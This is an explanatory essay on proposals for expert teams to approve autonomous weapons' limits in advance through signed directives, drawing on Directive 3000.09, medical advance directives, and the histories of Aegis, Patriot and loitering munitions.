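# Expert teams that approve autonomous military operations: lawyers, decision scientists, simulation experts, and who checks them

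## What does it mean to approve a machine's actions in advance?

Armed forces use machines that sometimes have to act when no person can step in. A warship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, and an underwater drone may travel where no radio signal reaches it. People therefore have to approve such a machine's actions before it sets out. This means setting limits, hours or weeks ahead, on the area, the length of the mission, the kinds of target and the conditions under which the machine must stop. The machine then acts within those limits without further approval.

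In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposed that an expert team should do this work. The team would include a commander, legal advisers, simulation experts, technologists, people with operational experience, and decision scientists, who study how people choose under uncertainty and how they could choose better. Before a mission, the team would work through scenarios and set the machine's decision parameters, the limits just described. The commander would then sign an advance control directive, a document that records these parameters. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers the idea as a starting point for lawyers to work on.

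When a person approves a machine's actions in advance, the machine acts on that decision later, perhaps with fatal results. Devitt asks whether the person can bear responsibility for what happens then.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support software

Devitt takes the definition of an autonomous weapon system from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies the term to any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A weapon that an operator monitors and can override is still autonomous if it can attack without further input from the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous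 even though they guide themselves after launch, because crews fire them in a way that makes the seeker likely to encounter only the chosen targets.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely a person has chosen its target. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous. If the operator names only a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find examples, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group under Directive 3000.09. Approving an autonomous weapon's actions in advance therefore mostly means approving a description, without anyone having looked at the particular tank the weapon will destroy.

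These definitions are less settled than their wording suggests. The semi-autonomous class depends on what the users intend, so the same hardware can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the deadline as 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, so any replacement may define the classes differently. The 2023 edition also leaves out mines, unarmed craft and cyber operations. Devitt's wider proposal includes cyber defences and unarmed vessels, which can still damage a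 protected reef or stray into another state's waters.

An AI decision-support system, by contrast, is software that analyses data and gives people information or recommendations, which may include targets. Such software has a long history. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. They may compare a person's movements with those of suspected fighters and put the person's name on a list, or suggest which munition suits a target.

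*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two technologies. Decision-support software informs people who are making a decision now, whereas an autonomous weapon carries out an earlier one. People choose general types of target in advance, and the weapon applies those types to particular objects during the attack. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

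In practice, it can be hard to separate decision-support software from autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. They also warn that decision-support software effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator approves every recommendation without thought. CSIS goes further and argues that software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Devitt expects planners to use AI to model the outcomes of many possible plans, so software that only informs people may still help shape the limits approved in advance for a weapon.

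### Four situations in which nobody can step in

The case for advance approval starts from the ways real-time supervision fails. Devitt describes three, and adds a fourth when explaining what an advance control directive would govern.

Some events are too fast for a person to supervise. When an automatic countermeasure fires at an incoming missile, the exchange may be over before anyone has understood it. Other events are so slow that overseers lose attention and, with it, their sense that they are in charge. An uncrewed vessel crossing the deep ocean at a few knots may do nothing of note for days, and Devitt compares overseeing it to watching grass grow. There may also be too many machines. One person might follow a single drone but not every member of a swarm, and the military writer Mick Ryan, whom Devitt cites, imagines a task force in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand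 robots. The communication link may also break. Devitt gives the example of a robot that loses contact with the surface while searching a collapsed mine for survivors, and in war an enemy may jam the signal.

These reasons for advance approval are not equally strong. A broken link prevents people from intervening at all, and a fast enough missile comes close to doing so. In a slow operation, an alarm can still bring a person back as long as the link holds. Devitt reports that the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, already works roughly this way. It sails itself until it has to avoid a collision or otherwise needs oversight, and then a remote operator takes over. Slow operations therefore need advance approval mainly when they are also out of contact, as they often are under water. A force also partly chooses how many drones to launch, so if it launches more than its people can follow,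 it has created the need for advance approval itself.

### How a headquarters decides on force

People already make many decisions before a military force fires, and advance approval would be added to them. A commander has the authority to use force and is accountable for its use. A staff of officers gathers intelligence and drafts plans. A legal adviser, in US forces usually a military lawyer called a judge advocate, tells the commander what the law of armed conflict allows. Orders called rules of engagement set out when and how the force may use its weapons, and they are often stricter than the law.

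Armed forces choose targets in a cycle. National doctrines divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases. People first set the goals of the campaign. They then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. In the third phase they carry out the mission, which includes finding and striking the target, and in the fourth they assess the result. The phases overlap and repeat. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that people at several levels of command take part, with separate steps for tracking, vetting and approving a target. An autonomous weapon operates only in the third phase, while decision-support software can be used in any of them, though its use for setting the highest goals is still mostly an aspiration.

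The decisions start even earlier. In Australia's system, which Devitt uses as a case study, they begin with government direction and design, followed by testing, legal review and certification, and then targeting permissions and rules of engagement for a particular operation. So advance approval is partly familiar. An autonomous weapon changes the last step, when someone on the spot compares the plan with what is actually there.

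Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy brigade's ammunition. The staff proposes attacking supply lorries along a stretch of road, the legal adviser examines the plan, and a pilot flies out to find them. The pilot sees that one lorry is carrying fleeing families and holds fire. An autonomous weapon with the same task would hold fire only if the planners had foreseen such a lorry and the weapon's sensors could distinguish it from a supply lorry.

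The pilot's restraint is also a legal duty. Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets them out. The International Committee of the Red Cross also lists them as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty.

- Distinction requires those who attack to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. It also protects a civilian who happens to be near a lawful target, who does not become a target by being there.
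- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions are the steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target. They include a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

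Blanchard and Bruun point out that users of an autonomous weapon make these assessments before they activate it. They worry that the assessments may go out of date, especially where the surroundings change quickly or the weapon operates for a long time. A road that was empty of civilians at dawn may be full of them by noon. Directive 3000.09 addresses part of this problem through design. It requires confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match its users' intentions, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator for further input. If the communications link is down, the weapon can only break off. Limits on time and area also do not by themselves enable the weapon to detect that civilians have moved onto the road.

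### In the loop, on the loop

Public argument about military AI usually centers on whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop." The loop is the repeated sequence in which a system senses something, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the system does not act until a person takes a step, such as pressing a button to fire. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The operator-supervised weapons of Directive 3000.09 have a human on the loop, although the directive uses neither phrase.

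Officials still use this vocabulary. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026, and NDTV ran their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the War Department (a name the administration has also used for the Department of Defense since September 2025) "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

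Both phrases describe a person who is involved at the moment of action, and they differ only in whether that person starts the attack or can stop it. Neither fits advance approval, where there may be nobody involved at that moment. The people who set the limits may be asleep, on another continent, or in a new post. Calling them "out of the loop" is accurate about the moment, but it hides the fact that they made a decision and that the weapon is acting on it. "In the loop" can also be stretched too far. If the decision to launch is the "critical operational decision", an official could say that a human was in the loop of an attack that no human foresaw. Devitt prefers to speak of command, which can leave a person responsible for a machine without constant control over it.

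Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify when they must do so. A careful decision a month before the attack might qualify. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this edition of the directive nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it.

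That second objection matters more when approval is given in advance. The pilot over the road was a check on the machine, and also on the staff, the legal adviser and the commander, because the pilot could see that their plan did not fit and could refuse to carry it out. When an expert team approves an autonomous mission, nobody after them can do this. If the team misjudges how many civilians use a road, or trusts a simulation that left them out, the mistake becomes part of the weapon's limits, and the weapon may do harm while staying within them. US policy requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons before they enter service, but the team sets its parameters later, for a single mission. This leaves open who checks the team's judgement before the machine acts on it.

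## What would the expert team do, and in what order?

Devitt bases the order of the team's work on eight functions of a headquarters, which the historian Martin van Creveld listed in *Command in War* (1985). They begin with collecting information and end with feedback on how the orders turned out, and then the cycle repeats. Normally people perform all eight during the operation. Devitt splits each function into two parts. People do the first part beforehand, mostly in simulation, and she calls this advance control planning. The machine does the second part later, under the signed directive.

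| Function | What people do beforehand | What the machine does later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect information | Assemble past data on their own forces and the enemy, and on likely weather and terrain | Collects live data and notes any difference from the data in the directive |
| 2. Store, sort and display it | Build digital copies of the battlefield for simulation | Processes information with the on-board components that the directive requires |
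| 3. Assess the situation | The expert team assesses scenarios and supplies decision parameters | Compares sensor data with the scenarios in the directive |
| 4. Analyse objectives and find means | Compare alternative means and supply action parameters | Uses the means already chosen, according to the situation and their chance of success |
| 5. Decide | Make decisions in simulation, and supply options and trigger conditions | Decides within the directive as conditions change, for example when a loss of fuel shortens its range |
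| 6. Plan | Work out the sequence of actions | Follows the sequence |
| 7. Send orders and check that recipients understand them | Send simulated orders and verify that the machine receives and interprets them properly | Carries out the orders within the parameters |
| 8. Monitor the results | Use feedback from simulation to adjust the parameters | Records its actions and sends the record to the commander when contact resumes |

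The expert team appears in the third row, where Devitt names its six kinds of member, from the commander to the decision scientists. They go through scenarios at real, fast and slow speeds to derive the decision parameters. She does not assign the later rows to anyone. Presumably the same people would do that work, since setting the trigger for an attack takes as much legal and operational knowledge as assessing the situation does. She also does not explain how the members should divide the work, or what happens if the lawyer thinks a limit is too loose and the commander disagrees. The list of six is not firm, since elsewhere in the chapter she calls for experts in ethics and safety, and for specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines.

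The limits become more specific from row to row. On a mission against supply lorries, a decision parameter might be the minimum confidence required for the software to identify a vehicle as a military lorry. An action parameter might permit a small warhead but not a large one. A trigger condition might make the weapon turn back if the lorry stops beside houses, and the sequence of actions might have the weapon circle once before attacking.

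If the team requires 95 percent confidence, it has to state the conditions under which that number is reliable, and the machine has to detect when those conditions no longer hold. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot whose sensor reports 95 percent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure describes how well the object fits the software's model of a truck. A commander can rely on it in normal light, with vehicles like those in the training data. But in fog the software may classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy may put out cardboard wheels to fool it. Devitt concedes that detecting when the conditions no longer hold can be very difficult, and that some researchers compare it to problems that may be impossible to compute.

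Her table also has no rule for a situation that resembles none of the scenarios. Stopping is the obvious default, but it suits a weapon searching for lorries better than one defending a ship, because a defensive system that stops leaves the crew exposed.

### Changing the speed of events

Devitt argues that training can speed up quick, habitual reactions but not slow, reflective thought. She would therefore have the team do its careful reasoning in a simulation, where there is time for it and the speed of events can be changed. The team would watch a cyber countermeasure slowed down, so that its members can work through each decision and the probabilities behind it. They would watch a long undersea patrol sped up, so that decisions come often enough to hold their attention and they can judge whether the vessel behaves lawfully and does its job. For a swarm, Devitt would run many tests at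 high speed and show people the varied results, which they could use to write guidance.

Research on human attention supports this only indirectly, by linking boredom and low engagement to mind-wandering. As Devitt acknowledges, researchers using simulators have mostly studied people working in real time, and have recommended better displays or a different division of tasks rather than a change of tempo. Speeding up a patrol also means choosing which moments to keep. If a simulation expert cuts three hours in which a fishing boat drifts near the vessel, because nothing happened, the lawyer won't know to ask what the vessel would have done if the boat had come closer.

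### What the commander signs

The results of the planning go into the advance control directive. Devitt suggests nine contents and leaves the details to each state:

1. a general description of the machine, including its range, sensors, communications and vulnerabilities
2. assurances about the setting, such as terrain, weather and what the team requires
3. the types of mission that the directive authorises, with their parameters
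4. the rules that govern the mission, including legal obligations
5. the commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction
6. lines of responsibility, which separate functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised, and which cover any subordinates near the machine
7. safety procedures
8. arrangements for managing and retrieving a damaged machine
9. records of the machine's internal processes and its surroundings, for review after the mission

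Devitt includes a commander's values alongside fuel and range because she expects commanders' attitudes to risk to change what the machine may do. One commander might accept the loss of a small drone to get close pictures of the enemy, and another might not. This is ordinary discretion when only the drone is at risk. But when civilians are at risk, a bold commander and a cautious one could sign different limits for the same weapon on the same road. Anyone reviewing the two directives would need to know whether the difference came from the facts or from the commanders' temperaments.

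The planners also have to consider what the machine will not do. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, and asks whether it should help if helping would reveal its position. If the planners never thought of this, the vessel may sail past, and she holds that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action. She concedes that the first directive for a weapon might be laborious to write, but expects that armed forces would then build up a library of documents and update them with new test data.

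On top of the usual political, tactical and legal knowledge, the commander who signs needs five abilities on Devitt's list:

- reasoning through complex hypothetical scenarios
- knowing what the machine can do, how its software reasons and when it halts
- conveying intent to the machine and understanding its reports, including its measures of confidence
- following chains of cause and effect that run through both people and machines
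- reasoning with probabilities

Devitt also expects a different temperament. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, prized courage in the face of danger. She thinks an officer who plans in advance doesn't need that kind of courage, but does need patience for many hours of simulation, openness to experts from other fields, and the courage to accept responsibility for what the machine does. Each country would decide how much training to require. Devitt leaves open whether the officer who signs would also command in the field.

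### Planning a mine rescue

Devitt considers three kinds of directive less controversial because the surroundings are more certain and unintended harm is less likely: those for robots that go underground to find trapped miners, for smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and for autonomous counter-cyber operations. She does not work through any of them, but the mine rescue is simple enough to show how the functions fit together.

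Suppose a rescue service prepares for a roof fall in a particular mine, where radio signals fade after 200 metres. It has a tracked robot that carries water, a camera, a microphone and a gas sensor. Planners collect maps of the tunnels and past gas readings. A simulation expert builds a digital copy of the mine and varies what nobody can know beforehand, such as where the roof will fall. The expert team then runs the search many times in the simulation. A former rescuer suggests that the robot should treat rhythmic knocking as a sign of life, and an engineer reports that the battery lasts six hours.

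In one run the robot finds an injured man 400 metres in, with half its battery left and seven others still missing. It could stay with him, return at once to report where he is, or keep searching. The engineer can work out how far the battery will take it, and the decision scientist can help the team compare the miners' chances of survival under each choice. The lawyer can explain what duty the rescue service owes to a man its robot finds and then leaves. Expertise alone can't settle how to weigh one man against seven, so the commander decides. The robot will leave water, record the man's condition for ten minutes, and then search until a third of the battery remains. It may push loose rubble but may not touch a roof support. It may explore 50 metres of any tunnel missing from the map before turning back.

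The team then runs the simulation quickly through the long crawl and slowly through the seconds after a second roof fall. It finds that when fresh rubble cuts the robot off, the robot pushes until its battery is flat, so the team adds a limit of three attempts. Engineers load the orders and check that the robot interprets them as the team intended. When a real accident happens, planners add the day's shift list and the latest gas readings, the commander signs, and the robot goes in. Once it is back in radio range, it sends its record to the surface.

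Unlike the rescue robot in the mine, an armed machine faces an enemy who adapts and tries to deceive it. Its mistakes can also kill people who were in no danger before, whereas most of the robot's mistakes would leave the miners no worse off than if it had stayed outside. Devitt claims that if there is a justification for using an autonomous weapon in a particular case, a directive should set it out and open it to scrutiny. She does not claim that the rescue robot provides that justification.

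### Who approves the directive

Devitt wants the commanding officer who prepares and signs a directive to know the machine intimately. She suggests, "perhaps as a general rule", that a higher commander must understand the directive for each autonomous capability under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment. Senior leaders would need only a summary of the key decision points and mission parameters. But if the team that set the parameters also writes the summary, the summary won't include any mistakes the team missed.

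The machine keeps a record, which the commander receives when contact resumes. The force then uses it to review what happened and plan the next mission. Devitt also mentions in passing "the confidence of the state in ratifying such agreements", which suggests some approval above the commander, but she does not explain who would ratify a directive or what they would examine. The chapter and its 13 notes do not name an independent reviewer who would check the team's judgements before the machine acts.

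This matters for Devitt's account of responsibility, which she places on a single commander rather than on the team. She argues that commanders do not truly choose if they lack the relevant facts, and that a commander who was given partial information to serve someone's agenda could not be morally responsible for the decision. The commander's responsibility therefore depends on what the experts supply. A commander who relies on them for the law, the simulation and the probabilities has little way to notice what they left out.

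### An untested proposal

Devitt does not specify legal requirements or operational limits, and she notes that Australia, her case study, has not committed to the concept. No armed force appears to have published a trial of an advance control directive.

Published responses are also scarce. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) opens the handbook that contains her chapter and describes the chapter in one sentence, without assessing it. Wood (2026), a philosopher, defends the related view that limits set beforehand can keep a weapon under human control, but does not cite her. An April 2026 paper, *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, discusses her directives but uses "meaningful human command" differently. It starts from mission command, the military practice in which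 a commander states an intent and subordinates decide how to fulfil it. In the paper's model, an autonomous system would hold delegated authority within that intent, and accountability would rest on controls and norms shared across a team.

Devitt expects orders for machines to set out many more options than orders for people, who can interpret a general instruction. But she also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, and concludes that both autonomous systems and their commanders need to be agile. She does not explain how a machine can be agile while carrying out actions that people chose beforehand.

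### What happened to advance directives in medicine

There is no military trial to go by, so the nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Devitt got the idea. In an advance care directive, a patient states which treatments to give or withhold if the patient can no longer decide. These directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients near death were receiving tube feeding or resuscitation that they did not want. Devitt stresses that a directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with medical experts, rather than a single talk. She reasons that acts of war prepared with similar care and advice are more likely to count as responsible.

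She also cites the evidence against them. Morrison, in *Advance Directives/Care Planning* (2020), pointed to 80 systematic reviews, covering more than 1,660 studies, that found only limited, low-quality evidence that this planning changes outcomes for patients or families. He granted that directives matter for some groups, such as nursing-home residents with advanced dementia. He attributed the failure partly to most patients lacking the medical knowledge to plan well, and partly to hypothetical choices not reflecting the complexity and emotion of the real decision. A patient may adapt to a disability that once seemed unbearable, or want to live long enough to attend a wedding.

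Morrison's editorial drew several replies. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues objected that the studies used too many definitions, settings and outcomes to support a firm conclusion. They also blamed hospitals, which by default keep treating until no options remain, so a good plan can fail as soon as the patient reaches an emergency room. Two years later, Morrison and Hickman joined Periyakoil, von Gunten and colleagues in writing *Caught in a Loop with Advance Care Planning and Advance Directives* (2022). They accepted that three decades of research had not shown that patients received the care they wanted, though planning may ease the grief of relatives who decide for them.

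Devitt takes this as a serious warning to anyone who wants to use autonomous systems in confusing, unpredictable conflicts. She answers that such systems "are not human beings and they can be limited". People may be able to identify some functions they can plan for, and the machine will not withdraw from the agreement or depart from the actions it authorises.

How far this helps depends on why the medical directives failed. If Montgomery and colleagues are right, much of the fault lies with hospitals that do not honour the plan, and a machine that carries its directive on board avoids that problem. But if Morrison is right that people choose badly for situations they are only imagining, the machine will still carry out the bad choice. The commander is in the patient's position, and might well have judged differently on seeing the actual road. Restricting the machine to simple missions in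 predictable places would reduce this risk but also rule out many of the battlefields where armed forces want to use autonomous weapons.

The medical comparison also leaves out consent. Unlike a patient, who decides about their own body, a commander mostly decides about other people. Devitt responds to part of this by noting that commanders face risks too, including legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. But the civilians near the target have no part in the directive.

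Morrison recounts that medicine partly addressed unforeseen situations by supplementing the written directive with a health care proxy, a person the patient trusts to make decisions as they arise. Montgomery and colleagues see much of the value of planning in preparing families for those decisions. A machine that is out of contact has no proxy, so its written directive has to cover the decisions a proxy would have made.

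## How have armed forces set limits for automatic weapons before?

Advance control directives are untested, but armed forces have long set limits for automatic weapons. In May 1943, aircraft began dropping a torpedo nicknamed Fido, which detected the sound of German U-boats and steered towards it. Fido was the first mass-produced American weapon to work this way, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work. The aircrew had already chosen the submarine, so Fido needed few instructions. Later weapons guarded ships around the clock or searched for targets that nobody had seen, and their users had to specify much more beforehand.

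### Doctrine statements on warships

Aegis, a combat system that the US Navy first deployed in 1983, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, and the Navy's shipbuilding command, NAVSEA, writes that Aegis can go from detecting a target to engaging it in seconds. Nobody can assess a hundred targets in that time, so the crew stores rules in the computer beforehand.

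These rules are called doctrine statements. Each one specifies how the system responds to any radar track that meets certain conditions. The response can be a missile launch, but it can also be a filter. Defense Media Network mentions filters that keep slow-flying seabirds from overloading the computer that maintains the ship's picture of its surroundings.

In *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, an engineering report at Virginia Tech, Young (1992) describes a part of Aegis called Command and Decision, which holds both the doctrine and the ship's database of tracks. No weapon can engage a track that is missing from the database. In the version Young studied, warnings from beyond the horizon reached the captain's display only if somebody typed them in, so the doctrine couldn't take account of warnings that nobody had entered.

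The settings that ships use are not public, so this example is invented. Suppose a destroyer in the open ocean expects an attack by missiles that skim the waves. Its crew might write a statement covering any track that flies towards the ship at more than 800 kilometres an hour, below 50 metres, without a friendly identification signal. The speed excludes helicopters and the height excludes airliners, so very little besides an incoming missile would match. Near an airport, or with friendly jets flying low overhead, the same conditions would be less selective, and the crew would have to tighten them or require a person to approve each shot.

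Crews appear to write at least part of the doctrine themselves. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, covers a function for entering doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. The manuals must also explain what the system can and cannot do in its manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, to help combat-system personnel develop their ship's doctrine. The specification covers combat systems in general, not just Aegis. The captain presumably authorises the doctrine, since Young reports that the captain can order an engagement directly from a console.

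The modes differ in what the system may do without a person. Broadly, people make and carry out the decisions in a manual mode. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares an engagement and waits for someone to order it. In an automatic mode, it fires when a track meets the conditions, unless someone stops it. CNAS explains that automatic modes are meant for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. In the best-known Aegis disaster, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, people made the decision to fire rather than the automatic mode.

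The people who maintain an Aegis ship's doctrine are aboard the ship. They can change a rule when the ship enters busier waters, and they are in danger themselves if a rule is too strict. An expert team that writes limits for a distant machine may be unable to change them and may not have the same personal stake in getting them right.

### Patriot's borrowed rules

The history of Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, shows what can happen when an armed force moves limits from one setting to another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of that history. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems.

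Patriot, too, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly that high, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to identify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, so they mostly had to accept everything the system did or switch the mode off.

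When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991, crews needed that mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles in time. There were anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly hit friendly aircraft, but Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war overconfident. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

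During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The system wrongly classified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules of engagement let a crew fire at such a missile in self-defence, so the crew stayed within its limits, which depended on the system's classification.

Commanders then tried to add a check by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look, but they left the system in automatic mode. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley reports that the officer meant only to prepare. Because the batteries below were still in automatic mode, the order had the effect of an order to fire, and the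 first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after launch, and criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley considers the recommendation a judgement made in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An Army general described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley lists the difficulty of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens among the major causes, along with unwarranted trust in the automation.

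After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can hit before the crew gets permission to fire. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, similar incidents occurred when events did not follow the script.

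Hawley has a stake in his account, because he had warned the Army and the account shows that he was right. He still thinks that defence against a mass missile attack requires automation. He objects that the Army adopted Safeguard's automatic mode for Patriot without examining how Patriot's surroundings differed from Safeguard's.

That complaint also applies to the library of directives that Devitt expects armed forces to build up. Patriot's automatic mode was much like a directive from such a library, and it relied on assumptions about the airspace that were no longer true. An expert team that reuses a directive would need to recheck its assumptions, even if every parameter had worked well before.

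### Weapons that search an area

Aegis and Patriot engage threats that come within range. A loitering munition flies over an area and searches for a type of target, so its users choose most of its limits before launch. CNAS calls such weapons "bounded search weapons". The bounds are a library of approved target signatures, the size of the search area and the time allowed for the search. The weapon does not attack objects that match nothing in the library.

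The Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, from the early 1980s, shows how a weapon's search area can grow with time. A crew would fire it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon. If the missile detected nothing on arrival, it would search the area the ship could have reached by then. The radius of that area is the ship's top speed multiplied by the time since launch. A ship that can make 30 knots may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the radius has doubled and the area is four times as large, so the missile is more likely to come across some other ship first. The Navy never used the missile in combat and later withdrew it.

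After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to find missile launchers that crews hid after firing. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Its developers tested it successfully, but defence officials never fielded it. CNAS reports that they considered the risk of hitting the wrong target too high, especially when it searched larger areas or flew for longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

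In Iraq in 2003, the Army did use a weapon with a much smaller search area, an artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) describes how each shell released two submunitions on parachutes. Their sensors scanned a circle about 150 metres across for armoured vehicles, while LOCAAS could search an area roughly 9,000 times as large. The shells destroyed nearly 50 armoured vehicles.

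Tight limits on area and duration are not always necessary. The Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule that waited in deep water for a Soviet submarine. Its sonar ignored surface ships. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under water and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The mine could wait for a long time because almost everything that matched its target description was a lawful target.

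Deveraux argues that cost also held back the early loitering weapons, because commanders hesitated to spend an expensive munition on an area that might contain no target. He thinks cheap drones and artificial intelligence have now made the benefits outweigh the costs. Lower prices answer the objection about waste, but they don't make a military lorry easier to tell from a civilian one. They also let a force buy hundreds of weapons, so it could repeat the same mistake many times.

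### Deveraux's four pillars

Writing for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Deveraux wants the Pentagon to draw up general rules for using autonomous weapons. He argues that Directive 3000.09 explains how to develop them but tells commanders little about when and how to employ them. In his view, the Pentagon should list what people must do before launch, and a commander who has done it should count as having exercised "appropriate" human judgement. He groups the requirements under four pillars:

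- Certification covers the people who plan for and use the weapons. One organisation, such as the Army's school for artillery or for aviation, would own the training. Operators would earn a formal qualification through academic study and graded simulated missions.
- Authority determines who may release a weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. He warns against reserving the decision for the highest officials, which would make a tactical weapon too hard to use.
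- Restrictions limit targets and situations. The Pentagon might forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. For each mission, a checklist would make the staff state flight paths, engagement areas, the time a weapon may operate without human contact, and the reasons for using it at all.
- Accountability deals with what happens after a mistake. Units would report and investigate incidents, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it keeps for aviation.

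He then applies the pillars to three imagined missions, each of which has older precedents.

| Mission | What the weapons may attack | Where and when | Who plans and approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting critical targets | Command posts and long-range rocket launchers, recognised by signs such as tents with heavy radio emissions | Suspected enemy areas, in step with the rest of the operation | Certified planners at headquarters, under standing theatre orders or rules of engagement |
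| Protecting a unit with a "bubble" of drones | Enemy drones and other aircraft | One zone for flying and another for scanning and attacking | A certified operator with the unit, under a commander's order that states when to activate the swarm |
| Denying terrain with an "aerial minefield" | Armoured or tracked vehicles, or supply convoys on a chosen route | Set boundaries, perhaps only during a friendly offensive | Certified operators at the coordinating headquarters, under a published order |

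The drone bubble is closest to Aegis. Its targets are mostly machines, and an operator could supervise it on a tablet. But Deveraux would let the commander drop that supervision so the operator could join the fight if the unit came under attack or risked being overrun, which is when the situation would be most confused.

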